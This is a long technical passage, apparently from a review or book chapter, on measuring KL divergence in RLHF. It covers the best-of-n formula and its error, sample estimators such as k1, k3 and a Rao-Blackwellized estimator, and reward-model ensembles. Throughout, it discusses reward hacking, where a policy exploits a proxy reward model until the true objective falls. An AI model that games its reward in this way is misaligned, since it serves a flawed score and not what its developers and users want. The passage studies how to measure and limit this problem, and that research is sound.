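The first term is the probability that none of the n draws scores higher than y. The second is the probability that all of them score lower than y, in which case y was not drawn.

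On the line of ranks from 0 to 1, each response now occupies a stretch as long as its probability. The derivation above used the highest draw's exact position on the line, including its position within a stretch. The highest draw tends to land toward the upper end of its stretch, and the formula counts this as divergence even though every point in the stretch represents the same response. For a stretch from a to b, the excess is bⁿ − aⁿ times the KL divergence between the distribution of the highest draw's position within the stretch and a uniform distribution. KL divergence is never negative, so the formula can be too high but never too low.

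In Beirami and colleagues' simplest example, the model's only responses are the two sides of a fair coin, and the reward model prefers heads. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n tosses are tails, with probability 2⁻ⁿ. As n grows, the policy approaches one that always returns heads, and its KL approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, without ever exceeding it. The formula grows forever. The table compares it with the exact KL for the coin and for a model with 100 equally likely responses:

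| n | Formula (nats) | Coin | 100 equally likely responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 0.69 | 3.57 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.69 | 4.60 |

Ties have the same effect as repeats. Suppose a program marks solutions to a math problem as right or wrong, and the reference policy is right half the time. Best-of-n returns a correct solution if it sampled one, and otherwise an incorrect one. As in the coin example, the true KL stays below 0.69 nats for any n, even if the solutions are several pages long and no two are alike.

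Beirami and colleagues' proof assumes distinct scores and a finite number of responses. Mroueh extended the bound to tied scores and infinite sets of responses using the data processing inequality, by which passing two random variables through the same function can't increase the KL between them. Mroueh's proof starts from exponential variables, for which the formula is exact, and converts them first into rewards and then into responses, neither of which can increase the KL. The bound is exact if the rewards form a continuum and each reward belongs to only one response. Mroueh also bounds the KL in the other direction, from the reference policy to best-of-n, by n − 1 − log n. At n = 100, that bound is 94 nats, compared with 3.62 in the usual direction.

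The formula's error depends on how often responses repeat. Beirami and colleagues proved that the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two random responses are identical. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. The first bound equals four times the expected number of identical pairs among the n draws, so the formula is accurate when repeats are very unlikely.

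The bound on the formula's error is loose. With 100 equally likely responses and n = 10, it allows an error of 1.8 nats, more than the formula's value, but the actual error is about 0.0004 nats, rising to 0.04 nats at n = 100. In this example, the formula is accurate until n exceeds the number of responses.

The formula's error grows without limit as n increases. Let ε be the reference probability of the highest-scoring response. The true KL rises with n towards log(1/ε) but never exceeds it, so the error is at least log(nε) − 1. This lower bound is large once the highest-scoring response would be expected to appear many times among n draws.

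Between these extremes, the true curve can have steps that no formula depending on n alone could reproduce. Beirami and colleagues constructed a model with five responses, in which the best has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. Best-of-100 almost always returns the best of the four common responses. Its true KL is 1.41 nats, but the formula gives 3.62. KL stays near 1.41 until n reaches the thousands, then climbs towards 9.2 nats as the rare response starts to appear.

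### Estimating the true divergence

An exact calculation needs F(y), which would require the scores of all possible responses. The reference policy does supply the probability of any given response, and Beirami and colleagues built an estimator from that. For a kept response with reference probability ε, the estimate is

d_n(ε) = (1−ε)ⁿ [log n + (n−1) log(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] log([1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]/ε).

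This is the KL for a hypothetical model whose best response has probability ε and whose other responses form a continuum, so they never repeat. Best-of-n returns the best response whenever it is among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1−ε)ⁿ. The second term comes from this case, and the first term comes from the other responses.

If ε is the probability of the true highest-scoring response, d_n(ε) is a proven upper bound on the KL. But nobody knows which response that is, so Beirami and colleagues used the probability of whichever response best-of-n kept and averaged d_n(ε) over many runs. They conjectured, without proof, that this average is still an upper bound, and it held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests. For the coin at n = 4, the average is 0.50 nats, the true KL is 0.46, and the formula gives 0.64.

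Each estimate lies between zero and the formula's value, so the average can't be higher than the formula's value. If the conjecture is false, the average could be too low. Estimates also vary widely if best-of-n sometimes keeps a common response and sometimes a rare one.

The tests on a real language model used Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and four hand-picked prompts. For prompts with little variety in their responses, such as "What is the capital of France?", the formula was well above the estimate by around n = 20. Beirami and colleagues could not calculate the exact KL for these tests, so they checked the estimate against the proven bound, with ε estimated from 100 samples.

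The choice of rewards probably made the formula look worse than it usually is. In one test the reward was the response's log-probability, so the highest-scoring response was also the most common one and ε was as large as possible. In the other, shorter responses scored higher, and short responses repeat more often. With a reward model that gives higher scores to long, detailed answers, the top-scoring responses would hardly ever repeat.

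A typical set of prompts mixes both kinds. If one prompt in ten behaves like the coin and the others never produce repeats, best-of-1,000 has an average KL of 5.39 nats, about half a nat less than the formula gives. Gao and colleagues used n up to 60,000, where even fairly rare responses repeat. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", to which best-of-10 answered "A sponge". A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time would give it about 600 times in 60,000 samples.

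### How close best-of-n comes to the frontier

When the formula is exact, it shows how little room there is to beat best-of-n on proxy reward. If the proxy rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, no policy can gain more than √(2KL). Best-of-n gains the expected maximum of n draws from that distribution:

| n | KL (nats) | Gain of best-of-n | Highest possible gain | Share |
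|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 91% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 2.69 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 94% |

The tilted policy would match the gain of best-of-100 at a KL of 3.14 nats, compared with 3.62 for best-of-100. At these values of n, no training algorithm could beat best-of-n by more than about 10% at the same KL. If a plot of proxy reward shows reinforcement learning ahead by much more than that, either the rewards are far from normal or one of the axes is wrong.

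Best-of-n's advantage comes from how it selects responses. A simpler rule is to draw responses until one passes a fixed threshold. Beirami and colleagues showed that this rule's KL is log(1/w), where w is the share of responses that pass. At a KL of 3.62 nats, the rule gains 2.31 when rewards are normally distributed, or 86% of the limit.

If the vertical axis shows win rate against the reference policy, best-of-n comes closer still. Suppose we draw n + 1 responses, give n to best-of-n and use the last as the baseline. Each is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n+1). Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is also only an upper bound. Ties lower the win rate, and for the coin it never exceeds 75%. The policy with the highest win rate at a given KL tilts the reference policy by rank instead of by reward. Without repeats or ties, best-of-n needs at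 most 0.025 nats more KL than this policy to reach the same win rate, for any n.

These win rates assume that the reward model that picked the responses also judges them. The rate would be n/(n+1) even if the scores were random numbers, so a win rate is informative about the reward model's quality only if it comes from a different evaluator.

Best-of-n trades off win rate against KL almost optimally, but it can still be a different policy from the tilted one. Beirami and colleagues plotted both policies for a model with three responses, and their probabilities could differ considerably while their win-rate curves nearly coincided. As with checkpoints and penalty sweeps, two policies can have the same proxy reward at the same KL but different gold rewards.

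### Softer versions of best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws n responses and then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ). With a very small λ it is ordinary best-of-n, and with a very large λ it is the reference policy. As n grows with λ fixed, it approaches the tilted policy. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) bounded its KL for rewards between 0 and R by

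log( n / (1 + (n−1) exp(−R/λ)) ).

As λ goes to zero, this bound becomes log n, which is higher than the old formula by (n−1)/n. Plotting the bound as if it were the KL would therefore put best-of-100 at 4.61 nats instead of 3.62 and make soft best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-n with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and a language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. But they compared the two at equal n, where the softer choice also means less optimization, so ordinary best-of-n with a smaller n might have done as well.

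Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) partly answered this in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts with small proxies and a larger gold model. When the proxy led to overoptimization, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ reached the peak gold reward and stayed there at large n, while ordinary best-of-n peaked and then declined. Soft best-of-n therefore mainly protects against choosing too large an n. Their method for finding λ requires gold scores for a sample of responses.

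Khalaf and colleagues also introduced best-of-Poisson, in which the number of responses is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. The density at rank u is (μu + 1)exp(μ(u−1)), which is close to an exponential tilt by rank. With uniformly distributed rewards, the KL divergence of best-of-Poisson exceeds that of the tilted policy with the same average reward by at most 0.007 nats.

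This is a small improvement, since ordinary best-of-n is already within 0.025 nats on the same measure. Best-of-Poisson is more useful in practice because μ can take any value, whereas the KL of best-of-n jumps from 0 to 0.19 nats between n = 1 and n = 2. The KL formula for best-of-Poisson also assumes continuous ranks, so it becomes an upper bound when responses repeat.

Khalaf and colleagues claim in one theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative gold reward, the average under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. This is false as stated. Suppose responses are ranked by proxy reward, and the gold reward is 1 for those ranked between 0.5 and 0.8 and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average gold reward rises from 0.30 at n = 1 to 0.39 at n = 2, falls to 0.12 at n = 10, and rises again to 0.99 at n = 5,000. Published curves often have a single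 peak, but best-of-n does not guarantee one, so a search that assumes a single peak may settle on the wrong n.

### PPO against best-of-n in 2022

Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n and PPO against the same proxy reward models and found that PPO moved much further from the reference policy, as measured by KL. Under PPO, gold reward rose more slowly with KL and fell more slowly after the peak. They explained that best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, so its KL grows only with log n. Each PPO step starts from the policy produced by the last step, and without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

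The error in the formula can't explain this result. The formula gives an upper bound on the KL of best-of-n, so the true difference in KL was at least as large as the reported one. Part of the difference probably comes from the drift that builds up in unpenalized PPO runs. Best-of-n avoids this drift because it changes a response's probability only through the response's score. Since best-of-n is close to the frontier in the normal case, a method that needs several times as much KL for the same proxy reward must be far from it.

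According to the OpenAI post, reinforcement learning in settings such as summarization typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective started to fall. By the formula, best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to reach 10 nats. Because the formula is an upper bound, the n actually required is at least this large, and for a prompt whose best response is common, no n would be enough.

KL also doesn't measure the compute used to run the model. Best-of-n generates n responses for every answer, whereas a trained policy generates one. The post reports that for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 outperformed reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because it could visit many more websites. On a reward–KL plot, best-of-64 is at only 3.17 nats, which doesn't reflect the compute needed to generate 64 responses.

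Drift is one reason Gao and colleagues warned against comparing methods by KL. They also pointed out that a small, targeted change can alter behavior substantially while increasing KL only slightly. For example, a policy could raise the probability of one kind of response from one in a million to one in a hundred with a KL of only 0.08 nats.

They therefore also plotted gold reward against proxy reward, which removes KL from the comparison. The two methods looked much more alike on this plot. PPO at first needed more proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked at a higher level. A developer who could stop at the peak would therefore have got a better policy from PPO in this experiment, even though PPO looked less efficient on the KL plot. Beirami and colleagues' correction to the formula does not affect this plot, which does not use the formula.

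### One pool of samples for every n

The vertical positions of best-of-n points, which show average gold reward, also have a weakness. The direct way to measure this average for best-of-1,000 is to draw 1,000 responses, keep the one with the highest proxy reward, record its gold reward, and repeat many times. Gao and colleagues instead used an estimator from the WebGPT paper that needs fewer samples. It draws one pool of N responses per prompt and averages the gold reward of the selected response over every possible subset of size n.

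Nobody has to list the subsets. Sort the pool by proxy reward from worst to best. The response in position i is the best of a subset if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 responses below it. Its weight is therefore

C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimate is the weighted average of the gold rewards. For N = 4 and n = 2, the four weights from worst to best are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The estimator is unbiased, it has less noise than repeated random draws, and the same pool serves for every n up to N.

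However, estimates for large n rely on very few responses. In a pool of N responses, the top one has weight n/N. When n is half the pool, the top response gets half the weight, the next about a quarter, and so on, so the estimate is about as precise as an average of three independent responses per prompt. When n = N, the estimate uses only the top response.

Errors at different values of n are also correlated. For the riddle about holes and water, Gao and colleagues list the answer chosen at each of ten values of n. At 100, 300 and 1,000, it is the same wrong answer, about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At 3,000 and 10,000, the answers are both about a bore hole, with a gold score of 0.27. These five points therefore provide only two independent pieces of information.

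Averaging over many prompts reduces the noise but not the correlation between points on the curve. If the pools contain a few unusually bad high scorers, the whole right-hand side of the curve drops and still looks smooth. Smoothness is therefore not a sign of precision, and a curve fit that treats the points as independent will give error bars that are too narrow. Resampling whole prompts, with all their points, would give more accurate error bars.

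### What the correction changes

The formula places best-of-n points too far to the right. Proxy reward and proxy win rate rise with n, so on these measures best-of-n does better at each KL than the plot shows. Beirami and colleagues therefore call the published tradeoffs conservative. A finding that best-of-n beats reinforcement learning at equal KL still holds after the correction, but the opposite finding may not, especially if the margin is small, n is large or many prompts have short answers.

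For gold reward, this reasoning works only up to the peak. Beyond the peak, moving the falling curve to the left lowers it at every KL. The formula therefore makes best-of-n look better than it is in that region, because overoptimization starts at a smaller KL than the plot suggests. The peak's height and the n at which it occurs do not change.

Gao and colleagues' fitted curve for best-of-n still holds as a relationship between gold reward and n, because their horizontal axis was a function of n alone. Its successful extrapolation from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 therefore stands. The claim that gold reward peaks at a particular KL is weaker, because the true KL at the peak is lower than the formula's value by an unknown amount.

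The correction also affects plots that compare reward models with each other. Suppose a reference policy gives one stock answer half the time and otherwise never repeats itself. One reward model ranks the stock answer highest, so best-of-100 almost always returns it, with a true KL of 0.69 nats. Another ranks it lowest, which gives a true KL of 3.62 nats. The formula gives 3.62 for both, so a plot would show the two best-of-100 policies at the same distance from the reference policy, although the second is five times as far away as the first.

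Such a comparison is still fair at equal n, because both reward models chose from the same number of responses. Researchers still present such comparisons in terms of KL. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) reports a best-of-n test in which a standard reward model showed reward hacking as KL increased, while the paper's new model stayed aligned with the gold reward. If the KL in such a test comes from the formula, the horizontal axis depends only on n. The result then shows which reward model selects better responses as n grows, but not which one yields more gold reward per nat of KL.

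## Estimating KL from samples: an experiment on positive film reviews

A trained policy has no KL formula like the one for best-of-n, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. The several estimators in use can give different values for the same model. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compared them on a small model that writes film reviews. One popular estimator gave a value half a nat too low and was about sixteen times as noisy as the simplest one.

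### Why nobody computes the exact value

KL divergence is a sum over every possible response. GPT-2, the model in the experiment, picks each token (a word or a piece of one) from a vocabulary of about 50,000. That allows about 10⁹⁴ responses of 20 tokens, and real responses have no fixed length. Exact algorithms exist for some very simple language models, but Amini and colleagues do not expect one for neural networks.

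The probability of a single response is easy to compute because it is the product of the response's next-token probabilities. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* gives the usual code for sampled responses, which takes the difference between each token's two log-probabilities and sums the differences over the response.

### Four estimators

Three of the estimators come from a blog post by Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. For a response y drawn from the optimized policy π, let w = π₀(y)/π(y), the reference probability divided by the new one. Then

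k1 = −log w

k2 = ½(log w)²

k3 = w − 1 − log w.

The plain log-ratio, k1, is unbiased, so its average over many samples approaches the true KL. But it is negative for every response that has become less likely, so a small sample can give a negative estimate even though KL is never negative.

Squaring removes the sign problem, but k2 is biased. Its average is half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the squared KL, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes. This average is close to the KL when the two policies are similar but can be far off otherwise.

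Schulman designed k3 to be unbiased and non-negative. The average of w over samples from π is Σ π(y) × π₀(y)/π(y), which is the sum of the reference probabilities, or 1. Adding w − 1 to k1 therefore doesn't change its average. Since log w is never more than w − 1, k3 can't be negative.

The two-response model from the first section shows all three at work. The reference policy gives each response half the time and the optimized policy gives the first one 90% of the time:

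| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response (90%) | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Second response (10%) | −1.61 | 1.30 | 2.39 |
| Average (true KL 0.37) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Standard deviation | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

In this experiment, k3 is at least as noisy as k1. In Schulman's tests on pairs of normal distributions, k3 was less noisy. When the true KL was 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. At 0.5 nats, it was 2 times for k1 and 1.7 times for k3, while k2 was 25% too high on average. Schulman concluded that k3 seemed strictly better than k2, but did not test KL values above 0.5 nats.

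Amini and colleagues proved that the covariance of k1 and w is minus the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, so k3 has lower variance than k1 only if the variance of w is less than twice that sum. For Schulman's normal distributions, the variance of w is exp(2KL) − 1 and twice the sum is 4KL, so k3 has lower variance only when the KL is below about 0.63 nats. Published reward–KL curves extend to KL values far above this.

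The fourth estimator uses information that the other three discard. The model computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary to generate each token, but k1 uses only the probabilities of the sampled token. Amini and colleagues instead add up the exact KL divergence between the two policies' next-token distributions at each position of the sampled response. This is an example of Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces a random quantity with its conditional average. The resulting estimate is unbiased and never negative, and the extra arithmetic is small compared with the computation needed to run the model.

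Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is a choice between the two options in the table. After the first option, each policy chooses the second token with the same probabilities as the first, and after the other option the two policies agree. The true KL is 0.70 nats. Estimates from a single response have a standard deviation of 0.99 nats with k1 and 0.11 nats with the Rao-Blackwellized estimator, which varies only with which first token was sampled.

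The new estimator can have higher variance than k1, so Amini and colleagues' theorem that it never does is false as stated. Suppose the reference policy writes "good" with probability 0.2 and otherwise starts with "very", which it follows with "good" a quarter of the time. The optimized policy writes "good" half the time and "very good" half the time. Both responses have gone from a probability of 0.2 to 0.5, so k1 is log 2.5, or 0.92 nats, for every sample, and its variance is zero. The Rao-Blackwellized estimate varies, from 0.22 nats for "good" to 1.61 for "very good".

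The averaging reduces the variance of each token's term, but not necessarily the variance of the sum, because under k1 the terms of one response can offset each other. The proof doesn't account for this because it treats the terms as if they came from independent samples. In one case relevant to alignment, where a policy filters the reference policy's responses by a pass/fail test, k1 is exact because all the passing responses become likelier by the same factor. Real fine-tuned models are messier, and in the experiment the new estimator had the lowest variance.

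### The film-review experiment

The reference policy was a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on reviews from the film site IMDB. Amini and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses without a separate reward model, to train it to write positive reviews. They used 5,000 training examples. For each prompt, they sampled four continuations, formed all six pairs, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive one in each pair.

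They then took 512 reviews from the evaluation set, used the first two to eight tokens of each as a prompt, and drew 4,000 continuations per prompt from the trained model. All estimators used the same samples. With one sample per prompt, the estimates and their standard deviations were:

| Estimator | KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
| k3 | 6.28 ± 2.54 |
| k3 with the best weight on w − 1 | 6.76 ± 0.16 |
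| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 |

The reported standard deviations are for averages over the prompts and are much too small to be for single responses. If the log-ratios are roughly normal, their variance must be twice the KL, because w must average 1. The k1 value of a single response then has a mean of 6.76 nats and a standard deviation of 3.7 nats. Averaging over 512 prompts reduces that standard deviation to 0.16, which is the reported figure.

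The reduction from 0.16 to 0.11 is about what doubling the number of samples would achieve. This is useful, but k1 was already accurate to about 2% with one response per prompt. For the third row, Amini and colleagues used 1,000 samples to estimate the factor that minimizes the variance, then multiplied w − 1 by that factor instead of by 1. The gain was too small to show in the table. They also tried the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which weights each distinct response by its chance of appearing in the sample, and it did no better than k1.

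### Why k3 fell short

In theory k3 is unbiased, but its average of 6.28 is 0.48 nats below the k1 average. On any set of samples, the k3 average equals the k1 average plus the average of w minus 1, so w averaged about 0.52 in these samples, when its expected value is 1.

The missing half comes from responses that the trained model almost never writes. Amini and colleagues describe the extreme samples as negative reviews that were likely before training, so w is enormous when one appears. They saw the worst instability on neutral and negative prompts. They attribute the high variance to the extreme samples, but the low average to numerical instability in computing w.

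Rare samples could also explain the low average. Suppose again that log-ratios are normal with a KL of 6.76 nats. Half of the average of w then comes from responses with w above about 860, and the trained model writes such a response about once in 8,500 samples. With 4,000 samples per prompt, most prompts would have no such response.

The reported standard deviation understates the sampling error, because samples that miss the rare responses also miss most of the variance. Dividing 2.54 by the square root of 4,000 gives a standard error of only 0.04 nats, which would make the shortfall far too large for chance. But in the normal case the true standard deviation at one sample per prompt would be about 38 nats, and an error of half a nat in the final average would be unremarkable.

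k3 therefore usually underestimates KL slightly, but occasionally overestimates it hugely. Because w is positive, k3 can be at most 1 nat below k1 on the same samples, but it can exceed k1 by any amount. For example, one response with a ratio of 10,000 among 1,000 samples adds 10 nats.

The shortfall moves the film-review model from 2.60 to 2.51 on a square-root axis, which makes the method look more efficient than it is. On a frontier with normally distributed rewards, where reward rises by 1.41 standard deviations per unit of √KL, this shift corresponds to about 0.13 standard deviations of reward. A shift of the same size in nats has a larger effect near the origin, where the square root is steeper.

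This applies to k3 computed from the probability of a whole response. Training software usually applies k3 to each token, where the ratios are much closer to 1. If a response has 50 tokens that contribute equally to a KL of 6.76 nats, and the log-ratios are normal, the sum of the token-level k3 values has a standard deviation of about 1.4 nats, compared with 3.7 for k1 and about 860 for k3 on the whole response. The film-review result is therefore no reason to distrust a KL curve that sums token-level k3 values.

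The choice between tokens and whole responses matters even more for k2. When k2 is computed on whole responses and the log-ratios are normal, its average is KL + KL²/2, which would be 29.6 nats for the film-review model.

### Estimators inside training

So far the model has been fixed and only the measurement has varied. Changing the estimator inside the training loop also changes the model, because the KL penalty affects how the policy is updated. These updates depend on the penalty's gradient, which can be wrong even when the estimator is correct on average.

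Developers can either subtract the KL penalty from the reward or add it to the loss function and differentiate it. According to *SeRL* (2025), RLOO and Reinforce++ put k1 in the reward, while GRPO puts k3 in the loss. GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, became widely used after DeepSeek introduced it for mathematical reasoning.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that subtracting k1 from the reward gives an unbiased gradient of the penalized objective, while putting k1 in the loss amounts to having no penalty. The derivative of k1 is the derivative of log π(y). Its average over samples from π is the derivative of the total probability, which is zero because the total probability is always 1, so the term only adds noise to the gradient.

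With k3 in the loss, the derivative is (1 − w) times the derivative of log π(y). The 1 averages out for the same reason as before, leaving −Σ π₀(y)∇log π(y). This is the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), the divergence in the opposite direction. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) credits this result to Tang and Munos. In a language model, the result holds token by token. *A Comedy of Estimators* points out that the preceding text still comes from the optimized policy, so the penalty is not quite KL(π₀‖π) for whole responses either.

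The two directions nearly agree close to the reference policy and diverge further out. When the policy in the two-response model gives the first response 90% of the time, the pull back toward the reference policy, measured on the logit, is 0.20 for the true KL and 0.40 for k3 in the loss. At 99%, the figures are 0.05 and 0.49. If the first response earns a reward of 1, the second earns 0, and λ is 0.2, training with the correct penalty ends with the first response at 99.3% and a KL of 0.65 nats, while training with k3 in the loss ends at 91.0% and 0.39 nats.

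Two teams that report the same λ may therefore have applied quite different penalties. Even with unlimited training, a GRPO-style penalty sweep does not converge to the tilted policies, so its points can fall below the frontier on a plot of reward against KL(π‖π₀).

Moving k3 into the reward doesn't help. In the table for the two-response model, k3 is 0.14 for the first response and 2.39 for the second, which the policy already gives less probability than the reference does. Subtracting these values from the reward therefore pushes the policy further from the reference. In general, the penalty's gradient is the gradient of KL(π‖π₀) minus the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), so the penalty has almost no effect near the reference policy.

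By contrast, k2 is a biased estimate of KL, but its gradient is correct on average. The derivative of ½(log w)² is log(π(y)/π₀(y)) times the derivative of log π(y), the term that Amini and colleagues average in their standard gradient estimator. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs* compared k1, k2 and k3 in training diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it left to right. Only k2 gave stable and effective learning, but the test used whole-response estimates, where k3's ratios are least reliable. When k2 is applied to single tokens in the loss, its gradient omits the effect of early tokens on the divergence of later ones.

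### Training with the new estimator

Amini and colleagues derived a Rao-Blackwellized gradient estimator and compared it with the standard one, based on k1, in the film-review setting. They used RLOO, with the sentiment classifier's raw score for "positive" as the reward, and trained five models with each estimator at the same settings. Reward and KL both varied widely between runs with the standard estimator, while all five runs with the new one combined high reward with moderate KL.

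They then trained 18 models with each estimator, using penalty coefficients between 0.01 and 0.1, and plotted the final reward and KL of all 36. A model is on the joint frontier if no other model has a higher reward at the same or lower KL. Models trained with the new estimator made up 76% of this frontier, and 95% of the part where KL was below 5 nats.

A permutation test checks whether such a share could be due to chance. It shuffles the labels that record which estimator each model was trained with, recomputes the share, and repeats this many times. If the estimator had no effect, the share from the real labels should be similar to the shares from shuffled labels. Both shares were statistically significant, so the new estimator probably produced better models in this setting.

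The test does not measure how much better the models were. A model can be on the frontier by a small margin, so 76% is compatible with a small gain in reward. The same classifier was used to train and score the models, so the result applies only to proxy reward and does not show whether the new estimator delays overoptimization.

Measurement error can't explain the gap, because in the repeated runs the KL of both groups came from the same Rao-Blackwellized estimator, and measuring it with k1 showed the same trend. Bias in the gradient can't explain it either, since both gradient estimators are unbiased. The remaining candidate is gradient noise, which moves the policy in directions unrelated to reward and so can increase KL without improving reward.

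The main practical drawback of the new estimator is that it needs next-token probabilities for the whole vocabulary under both policies, whereas k1 needs two numbers per token. *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proposes summing over only the K most likely tokens.

### Sums, averages and mismatched samples

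Researchers who use the same estimator may still report different quantities as KL. The largest difference is between the sum over a response and the average per token. For example, a 50-token response with a total KL of 6.76 nats averages 0.14 nats per token. The theory of the frontier and the best-of-n formula both use the sum.

Averaging KL per token can reverse the ranking of two methods. If one model writes 100 tokens with a total KL of 10 nats and another writes 300 tokens with a total of 15 nats, the second has the higher total KL but half the KL per token. If a model learns to write longer answers, its per-token KL can therefore fall while its total KL rises.

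Cutting responses off at a maximum length can only reduce the total KL, because the total is a sum of expected next-token divergences, none of them negative. Leaving out the end-of-response token can also distort the estimate. Suppose training changes only the probability that the model stops after each sentence, from 0.5 to 0.1. The true KL is 3.68 nats. Code that ignores the final token counts the nine times the average response continues, at 0.59 nats each, but omits the −1.61 nats for stopping, so it gives 5.29 nats.

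Sampling temperature causes a subtler error. Developers often generate at a temperature below 1, which makes likely tokens even more likely, but compute log-probabilities at temperature 1. If the two-response model generates at a temperature of 0.5, it gives the first response 98.8% of the time. Scoring these samples at temperature 1 gives an average of 0.56 nats with k1 and 0.17 with k3. Neither matches the policy's true KL, which is 0.63 nats at temperature 0.5 and 0.37 nats at temperature 1.

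According to the documentation for PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, if the tokens did not come from the distribution being scored, k3 is still non-negative but no longer estimates the KL in either direction. A plausible-looking curve is therefore no evidence that the tokens were sampled correctly. In a reward–KL plot, the evaluator may also judge responses sampled at one temperature while the horizontal axis shows the KL at another.

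Stale samples cause a milder form of the same mismatch. For efficiency, training code generates a large batch and then updates the policy several times, so the later updates use responses from an older version, π_old. Weighting each response by π(y)/π_old(y) corrects for this. Amini and colleagues found that the PPO code in some open-source libraries applies this weight but averages log(π_old/π₀) instead of log(π/π₀). The resulting KL estimate is too low by KL(π‖π_old) on average, which PPO's limit on each update keeps small. They also warn against Rao-Blackwellizing this estimator in the obvious way, because it would then be a biased estimate of even the lower value.

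Researchers report KL as an average over prompts, so the result depends on which prompts they use, and a fair comparison of two methods requires the same prompts for both. On a square-root axis, the result also depends on whether they average before or after taking the square root. If one prompt has a KL of 1 nat and another has 9, the square root of the average is 2.24, while the average of the square roots is 2.

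None of these estimators works directly for best-of-n, which needs the separate one from Beirami and colleagues.

### Gaps larger than the error

With N independent responses and roughly normal log-ratios, the k1 estimate of KL has a standard error of about √(2KL/N). On a square-root axis, this becomes about 1/√(2N), regardless of the KL. With 500 responses, the standard error on that axis is about 0.03. The difference between two methods measured separately has a standard error of about 0.045, so horizontal gaps of less than 0.1 are within the noise.

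Even this is too pessimistic when the vertical axis is proxy reward, the same responses are used to estimate both reward and KL, and the policy is close to the tilted one. For the tilted policy, log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is r(y)/λ minus a constant. If the sampled responses score too high, the k1 estimate is too high by a proportional amount, and the point moves along the tangent to the frontier. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator is usually less noisy but lacks this property, so k1 can be the better choice for checking whether a policy is on the frontier.

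This kind of error can't explain large published gaps. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used many more nats of KL than best-of-n for the same gain, and no unbiased estimator with a few hundred samples would produce a difference that large by accident. They also found no gap in gold reward between penalized and unpenalized runs at equal KL, but that result holds only to within the measurement error of the points. The win rates of Ackermann and colleagues don't involve a KL estimate.

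KL gaps of half a nat or less between otherwise similar methods may be unreliable, especially if the KL was estimated with k3 on whole responses. More samples reduce random error but do not correct a wrong temperature, a missing final token or a per-token average. Those errors largely cancel when one team measures all its methods with the same code and the responses are of similar length, but not between papers, where a per-token average alone can change the horizontal axis by a factor of several hundred.

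## Reward-model ensembles: how the choice of evaluator changes the verdict

The height of a reward–KL curve depends on the evaluator, so two teams that agree exactly on KL can still disagree about whether a method works. Studies of reward-model ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models trained for the same task, show how much the evaluator can matter. In 2023, two teams tested ensembles using different evaluators. One reported that ensembles practically eliminated overoptimization under best-of-n, while the other reported that ensembles reduced it but left serious failures in place.

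### Three ways to combine scores

A reward model's mistakes depend partly on chance factors, such as its random initial weights. Optimizing a policy against a single model tends to produce responses that the model overrates. Comparing its scores with those of models that don't share its mistakes can reveal these responses.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tests three rules for combining the reward models' scores. Mean optimization averages them, worst-case optimization takes the lowest, and uncertainty-weighted optimization penalizes disagreement by subtracting a constant times the scores' variance from their mean.

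Suppose three reward models score three answers to the same question, and readers like only the correct one. With a constant of 0.5, the rules give:

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.10 |
| Repetitive | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.40 | 0.0 | −0.29 |
| Padded list | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

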